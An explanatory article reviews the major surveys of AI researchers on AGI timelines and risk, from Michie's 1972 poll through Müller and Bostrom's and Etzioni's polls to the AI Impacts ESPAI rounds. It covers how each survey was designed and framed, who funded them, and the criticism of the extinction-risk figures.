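# The major surveys of AI researchers on AGI timelines and risk, and who ran them

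## The early polls and the Müller and Bostrom survey, 1972 to 2016

The best-known surveys of AI researchers about human-level AI are those by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom at Oxford (2012 and 2013) and by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, in Berkeley (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024). Toby Walsh (2017), Ross Gruetzemacher (2018) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) also ran surveys. The oldest known survey is a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, which the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie reported in *Nature*.

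Respondents to these surveys estimate when AI will be able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, which is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of the organisers also asked whether its arrival would be good or bad for humanity. Michie (1973) explained in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that he polled subjective opinion because he could find no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would move.

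### What such a survey needs

A survey's results depend a good deal on whom the organisers choose to invite. Researchers publishing at a machine-learning conference and delegates to a conference on building AGI can both be counted as AI experts, though many of the delegates have staked their careers on AGI being possible. The response rate, the share of those invited who answer, ranges from 10% to 65% among the polls below. A low rate skews the results if the people who don't answer hold different views from those who do, which is called non-response bias. The suspicion here is that researchers who find talk of human-level AI silly will ignore the invitation.

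Surveys also use different definitions of advanced AI, so their dates can't be compared directly. Müller and Bostrom used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Grace's team later used the same abbreviation for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that has since grown to 20 surveys, also includes definitions based on passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) and on matching the human brain in function.

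If an organiser asks for one date, nobody can tell whether the answer is a best guess or the year by which the respondent sees a 50% chance. Since 2009, several teams have instead asked for the years by which respondents see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and have reported the median, or middle, answer. Answers can still change with wording that should not matter, which is called a framing effect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues measured one in 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

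### Four early polls

Michie's poll takes up two paragraphs and one graph near the end of a long article about chess programs and robots. The respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie did not describe how the respondents were chosen, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. They estimated the number of years until a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", apparently by choosing among five horizons. Nobody chose 5 years, one chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62 and are almost certainly head counts.

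The median answer was thus 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that this was more years away than the median in almost every later survey up to then, which fits badly with the idea that early researchers always promised success within twenty years. She acknowledged that the coarse answer options may have led people who meant 35 years to choose 50.

The poll also included a question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents still expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Michie thought that complete working models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off, but he put off discussing how long it would take to get from there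 to near-human performance. He also relayed a warning from a 1972 meeting at Lake Como that city dwellers might come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. The suggested remedies included program auditing. Powell (2023), a historical study of a Lake Como conference held that year, criticizes the participants for predicting risks but putting off acting on them, and argues that they were disingenuous when they pleaded that it was too early to speculate.

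In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that launched the field. The organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, had attendees answer multiple-choice questions on wireless voting devices. Müller was there, and he and Bostrom later obtained the unpublished counts. One question was when, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "never", 50 were for "more than 50 years", and 23 were for something sooner.

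This poll has the largest share of outright disbelief of any poll in this section. The voters included every living participant of the 1956 project and a contingent of graduate students. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* includes a caution from Luke Muehlhauser, who thought many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. The other votes from that day lend this some support. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, only 21% of 89 voters chose "never". The phrase "every other aspect" probably accounts for part of the difference.

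Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, reported the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009 for researchers who work directly on general intelligence. Six of the 21 were PhD students and one was a patent attorney. The survey asked about four milestones. The median years for a 50% chance of reaching the first three were 2030 for doing the work of a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Every respondent placed the fourth, superhuman intelligence, last or level with the others, but they disagreed about the order of the first three. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority.

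Respondents to the AGI-09 survey estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit, rating each case separately. Four of them put it above 60% in all three cases, and the others' estimates varied widely.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the group as probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing, which seems right. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, the organisers' magazine summary (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), says that the answers prove nothing about the future but do show that the idea of human-level AI being around the corner "is not a fringe belief". A survey of 21 enthusiasts can show that some informed people hold a view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

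Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre for research on large risks to humanity. They handed out a paper survey at the institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, and 35 people, about 41% of those present, returned it. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) defined the target as a machine able to take a person's place in almost any kind of mental work, even work that calls for social skills, common sense or original scientific ideas. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Individual answers for the 50% year ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two respondents thought such a machine was impossible.

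On consequences, respondents put most weight on the two extremes, and many individuals gave high probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Philosophers and computer scientists did not differ measurably. The organisers wanted readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", and Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), added in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

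### Müller and Bostrom, 2012 and 2013

Müller, a philosopher of AI at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki with a post at Oxford, ran a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI. Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly exceed human ability and why they might be catastrophic. Some people worried about such machines and others thought they were science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed. They thought the earlier polls were too small and too narrow. In the invitation, they told recipients that the answers would go into Bostrom's book.

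Müller and Bostrom polled four groups. PT-AI was the audience of Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims for AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's most famous critic, gave a keynote there. AGI was the audience of two linked conferences at Oxford in December 2012, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. EETN was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search. The Greek association's invitation went to a mailing list, while everyone in the other groups got a unique link and up to two reminders. Someone who belonged to two groups answered once and was counted in both.

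Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "AGI" because these would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They later regretted leaving "most professions" vague, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and picked a year between 2012 and 5000, or "never", for each of the three probabilities.

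| | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers / invited | 43 / 88 | 72 / 111 | 26 / 250 | 29 / 100 | 170 / 549 |
| Response rate | 49% | 65% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance (median) | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
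| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Outcome "on balance bad" (mean) | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" (mean) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

The average year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people chose dates many centuries away. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of both the averages and the medians. This makes the 90% dates in the table somewhat too early, since 16.5% of respondents chose "never" at that level. It has little effect on the 50% dates, for which 4% chose "never".

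Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. For the last question, they divided 100 points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey's most widely quoted figure is the combined chance of the two bad outcomes, which was 31%, or "about one in three" in the paper's abstract. Müller and Bostrom report it under a heading about superintelligence, though the question was about HLMI.

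### Was the sample friendly?

Two thirds of the answers to the Müller and Bostrom survey came from people who had attended conferences that one of the two had organised or hosted. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the 2016 AI Impacts survey as a better cross-section of the field and said the earlier survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences".

The survey's reliance on conference attendees had little effect on its dates. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers and pulled the pooled 50% date to 2040, while the other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050. The 10% dates for all four groups fall within four years of one another. Using only the TOP100 answers makes the 50% date about a decade later than the pooled one.

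It applies more strongly to the answers on speed and risk. The AGI group thought superintelligence was nearly certain within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors (the TOP100 group) gave it even odds. The AGI group's mean probability of existential catastrophe was three times that of the TOP100. The two groups from outside the conferences put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five, so the pooled "one in three" overstates what mainstream researchers said.

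Enthusiasm for AGI can't be the whole explanation, though, because the sceptical philosophers at PT-AI were nearly as pessimistic as the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference to a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which doesn't fit well with their description, a few pages earlier, of the vast majority of the AGI group as doing technical work. Perhaps people who go to conferences on the long-run future of AI have thought about how it might go wrong, or were already afraid that it would, but we can't tell which from the data.

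The outside groups have a different weakness, since 71% of the TOP100 and 90% of the Greek researchers never answered. Dreyfus refused, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and let the organisers quote him. To find out whether other non-respondents agreed with him, the organisers picked 28 at random from PT-AI and the TOP100 and urged them by personal email to take part. Three responded. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support in this for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later than respondents do, but conceded that three responses were too few for confidence.

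Some who did answer also had doubts about the survey. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent compares HLMI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel. The respondent's point was that a barrier can emerge that nobody foresaw.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts and that nobody should take the results for well-founded predictions. But they went further than their data in concluding that the answers were reason enough to research the effects of superintelligence "before it is too late", and in saying they knew of no compelling reason to expect either that progress would halt or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. Bostrom gave more weight to later dates than his respondents did, writing in *Superintelligence* that the survey medians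 "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the book and its surveys had given the public a false picture of the field. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the wording, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) answered, choosing from four options: none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

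Etzioni added the last two shares together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the Fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge's account of the article quoted some of the Fellows' comments, including "Centuries most likely. But not never."

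Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale and later organised surveys himself. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had been one of Etzioni's 80 respondents. They objected first that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of their TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still very worried. He and Dafoe argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention, as climate change does. They also said the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

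The two polls agree on the dates, which can be checked without relying on Dafoe and Russell. Twenty-five years from Etzioni's poll was 2041. The median TOP100 respondent saw an even chance of HLMI only by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within another 30 years after that. On Etzioni's form, that respondent would have chosen "more than 25 years". So would someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041, because the form had no place for probabilities, and the same option covered both 2045 and the year 3000.

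The Fellows do look more sceptical in one respect. A quarter of them answered "never", while 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said HLMI would never reach an even chance. Part of the gap must come from the difference in what was asked. The Fellows were asked about surpassing the best minds in practically every field, including in wisdom and social skills, which is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical worker. But the Fellows may also be somewhat more sceptical. Etzioni had the better sample of the established field, with nearly three times as many answers as the TOP100 group gave and a higher response rate, but his one question could not support his conclusion about danger.

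Etzioni's own reasons for doubting the danger had little to do with dates. He argued that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted a year before the poll. In November 2016 he replied to his two critics. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still held that data should settle claims about risk. Some years later he named fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems as warning signs that AGI was near, in a piece that the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises.

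## Katja Grace and AI Impacts: how the surveys are run and what they say about timing

In May 2016, two months after Etzioni's poll, Katja Grace and four colleagues began sending a much longer questionnaire to machine-learning researchers. This was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on its results was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. She led further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in October 2025 she said the 2024 results were "coming soon".

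### The people and the money

AI Impacts is a small nonprofit that researches questions about the future of AI. Grace founded it in 2014 with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* lists her as co-founder and lead researcher. She had earlier written a report on algorithmic progress for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Around 2023, AI Impacts was doing its new work at the institute.

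Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey were John Salvatier of AI Impacts, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang of Yale. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 survey, and Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Salvatier analysed the data. For 2023 the team grew to include Julia Fabienne Sandkühler of Bonn's psychology department, Jan Brauner of Oxford's computer science department, and Harlan Stewart, Stephen Thomas and Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts.

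AI Impacts lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors as supporters, and the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute among its past supporters. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* records a grant of $364,893 in June 2022, and according to EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $450,000 in total by July of that year. These two funders paid for the research on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying for it.

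Several of these funders also support work on preventing AI catastrophes, so critics have asked whether the team slants its surveys to please them. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but a team's interests can also shape which questions it thinks worth asking. Outsiders can check for this because the team publishes its questions and anonymised data.

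### Whom the team asks, and how

The team writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 the venues were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because another survey team was using the other half. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. This method avoids Müller and Bostrom's dependence on people who attend meetings about the future of AI, but it selects for skill at research, which may have little to do with skill at forecasting.

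For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and sent an announcement before the survey itself. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They first surveyed two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, offering one group $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. They sent at least four reminders. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, and the survey took them a median of 16 minutes.

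The survey stayed that short because the software assigned each person a random selection of questions, including four of the 39 tasks on the team's list of milestones, so each task drew about 250 estimates. Most respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, which the team defines as covering every task. A smaller group estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the later rounds, the team told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

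### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent who estimates when a milestone will be reached gives three years, each paired with a probability. To combine thousands of these answers, the team needs each person's probability for every year, including years nobody mentioned.

The team fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. This is a standard curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, and its form depends on two numbers, a shape and a scale. A program searches for the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the points. The team then averages the heights of all the curves for each year. Newspapers quote the year in which this average curve, the aggregate forecast, reaches 50%.

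Take two invented respondents. Ana gives 10%, 50% and 90% chances of HLMI within 3, 10 and 23 years. Ben gives the same chances within 30, 100 and 230 years. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 fit both almost perfectly, and in that case the formula is simple:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

Here t is the number of years from now and s is the scale, which is about 6 for Ana and 60 for Ben. After 10 years, Ana's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at 1%, so the average is about 25%. After 26 years, the curves are at 93% and 7%, so the average reaches 50%. The average doesn't reach 75% until year 100.

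The aggregate forecast for these two is therefore an even chance of HLMI within 26 years, although Ana thinks it will almost certainly have arrived by then and Ben thinks it almost certainly won't have. The real aggregates also combine people who disagree this much, so "researchers expect HLMI by 2047" poorly describes what most of them individually expect.

### The dates

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
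|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 (half the authors) | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere. The 2016 survey's date for FAOL is sometimes given as 2138, probably because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 122 years in the text and 120 in the abstract. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first gave the HLMI date as 2059, before the team changed its code and data cleaning. The same page reports that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years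 had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only about two years earlier.

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is a real change of opinion. The wording stayed the same, and the four new venues can't explain the drop, since their authors' HLMI date was within a few months of the date given by NeurIPS and ICML authors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, as did two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Forecasts for the 32 tasks included in both rounds changed much less, moving one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Perhaps researchers revised their view of the field as a whole more than their view of any particular problem, although most of the tasks were already forecast to be only a few years off, so their dates had less room to move.

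Forecasts differed widely depending on where respondents had studied. In 2016 the aggregate forecast put HLMI 30 years away among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years away among those with degrees from North America. Seniority and citation counts did not predict forecasts. The regional gap had shrunk by 2023, when the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

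Respondents also estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median for two years was 10% in all three rounds, while the median for 30 years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the later rounds. Other respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29% called this likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

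### Why the wording matters so much

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The difference was even larger in the two earlier rounds. The team says it doesn't know what causes the gap.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have assumed that occupations, but not tasks, include physical work, or considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite being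 told not to.

The 2016 estimates for single jobs lend some support to the idea that particular jobs matter. The median estimates for automating AI research ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those from North America, while the forecast for machines doing every task was 45 years. The gap therefore appeared even when respondents considered only one occupation. But they didn't think every job was far from automation, since they put truck drivers 10 to 13 years away. They were especially doubtful that their own work would be automated soon. When respondents in 2023 named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical".

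The other framing effect is that the HLMI estimate was 17 years when the team fixed the probabilities and 34 when it fixed the years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the effect is present in the answers before any curve-fitting. In the group asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median answer was in 20 years. In the group asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. For FAOL, the median answer was a 50% chance in 70 years from the first group and only a 10% chance within 50 years from the second.

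One possible reason is that a person asked for a year has to name one, while a person asked for a probability can write 0%, as at least half did when asked about FAOL within ten years. Psychologists had found the same kind of difference in other forecasts, but in 2017 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version was more accurate. They have given the two equal weight ever since.

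The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between 2040 and 2057, and the same survey's question about occupations gives 2116, so no single date represents what AI researchers expect. Changes between rounds are easier to trust because the team has kept its wording almost identical, so any bias it introduces should be roughly the same each time.

A third method gave a result close to the HLMI figure. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and the team extended that rate forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is only a rough check, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

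### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with new code, which AI Impacts plans to use for future rounds. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't in general pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent had given a 90% chance by a certain year, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% for that year. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the aggregate hardly changed.

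Replacing the average with the median mattered more. Suppose a third respondent gives the same answers as Ben. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 57 years, while the median curve is Ben's and reaches it after 100. A confident minority influences the average but may have no effect on the median. Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, and I don't think the data show which is better.

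His most consequential change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two versions of one question. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He did this partly because people were quoting only the earlier HLMI date. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and 13 gave neither.

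Pooling the answers makes it harder to cherry-pick a date, but 2073 is a midpoint between two sets of answers that nobody has reconciled, and it would shift if the team gave one question more weight. I think his other recommendation, to show how far respondents disagree, is plainly right. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%.

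### Forecasts against events

In 2017 Grace and colleagues noted that their respondents' accuracy could eventually be tested, because the respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones in that round at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. The forecasts have a mixed record, with some milestones arriving earlier than predicted and others later.

The respondents expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, but when the team asked again in 2023, researchers still put this in the future. The earlier respondents were more accurate about when AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high grades. They expected this by 2026, and chatbots could do it a few years sooner, within a year or so of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

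Researchers surveyed in 2016 were much too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, around 2050. By 2023, researchers expected it within ten years. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school pupils, in July 2024.

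In 2023 the team added a milestone for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Researchers were similarly cautious about this one, forecasting that it would take 27 years, until 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. In November 2026, 24 years before that date, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Whether the proof fully meets the milestone depends on how much the people involved contributed.

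The forecast was odd even at the time, because it put solving such a problem three years later than HLMI, when machines would supposedly do every task better than people. Different random groups answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent, but the two aggregate forecasts are hard to reconcile.

A milestone that arrives earlier than predicted doesn't refute a forecast that allowed some chance of early arrival, and the absence of HLMI in 2025 doesn't count against the 10% chance that respondents gave it in 2016. A handful of milestones also can't show how accurate the other forecasts were. Of 18 tasks that the team compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. This shift may partly reflect the survey's design, because the team kept tasks on the list even if AI had already done them, and respondents couldn't give dates in the past. For example,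 the 2016 forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was about 2020, so any answer given in 2023 had to be later.

Grace and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users choose to spend time forecasting, and their question defines the goal differently from the survey, so the eight-year shift is more informative than the gap between their dates and the survey's.

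## Katja Grace and AI Impacts: the extinction question and its critics

In January 2024, news outlets around the world reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Much of the criticism of ESPAI concerns this figure, which came from the survey's 2023 round. It is the median of answers that ranged from 0% to near certainty, and it covers more than extinction.

### The four questions

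Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The scale was much like Müller and Bostrom's.

The second question came in three versions, and the software picked one at random for each person. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version named the cause as human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording. Grace and colleagues report these results:

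| | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | not asked | 10% | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14% | 41% |

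Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the version about control should have drawn lower answers than the basic one, but it drew higher answers in both years. The difference is smaller than the medians suggest, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% in one group and 51% in the other, and passing 50% was enough to double the median. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, but with groups of this size the gap could also be chance.

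The median answer was 5%, and about four in ten of the same respondents gave at least 10%. These findings are consistent. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 13%, and two of the five gave at least 10%. The real answers to the 100-year version of the question look much like this. A few people who think catastrophe is likely pull the mean well above the typical researcher's estimate, and the median doesn't show how worried the more worried half are.

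In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but researchers' estimates of the risk fell. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. Over the longer term, researchers have become less optimistic. Their median probability for extremely good outcomes was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later surveys. Support for putting more effort into AI safety research grew from 49% of respondents in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

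### The wording, the funders and Grace's own views

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

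That objection applies only to the question about long-run outcomes. The three extinction questions do not ask respondents to assume HLMI, and respondents gave somewhat higher answers to them, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Dietterich's wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because the survey brings up extinction with people who might never have raised it themselves. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that half the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. This makes the survey less focused on extinction than Dietterich suggests, but it doesn't show what people would have said unprompted.

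Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. He is right about most of the wording, so two people who both answered 5% may have had quite different events in mind.

Other critics distrust the funders, several of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that some people in the field think the movement's focus on extinction comes at the expense of other issues. Nobody has produced evidence that a funder influenced the results, and the team's own convictions are a likelier source of bias.

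Grace takes the danger seriously but does not think catastrophe is inevitable. Her essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) examines gaps in the usual argument for extinction risk and concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she could not see why anyone would consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published late that year, she argued that people worried about AI had too quickly dismissed the option of slowing it. When Scientific American asked about bias, she pointed to her writing on the counterarguments and said that beliefs at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

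Grace's interests show in the choice of questions. Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would do what people literally asked for, which may not be what they want. The survey included no opposing argument. Of those who read the summary, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In 2023, the team also began asking which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

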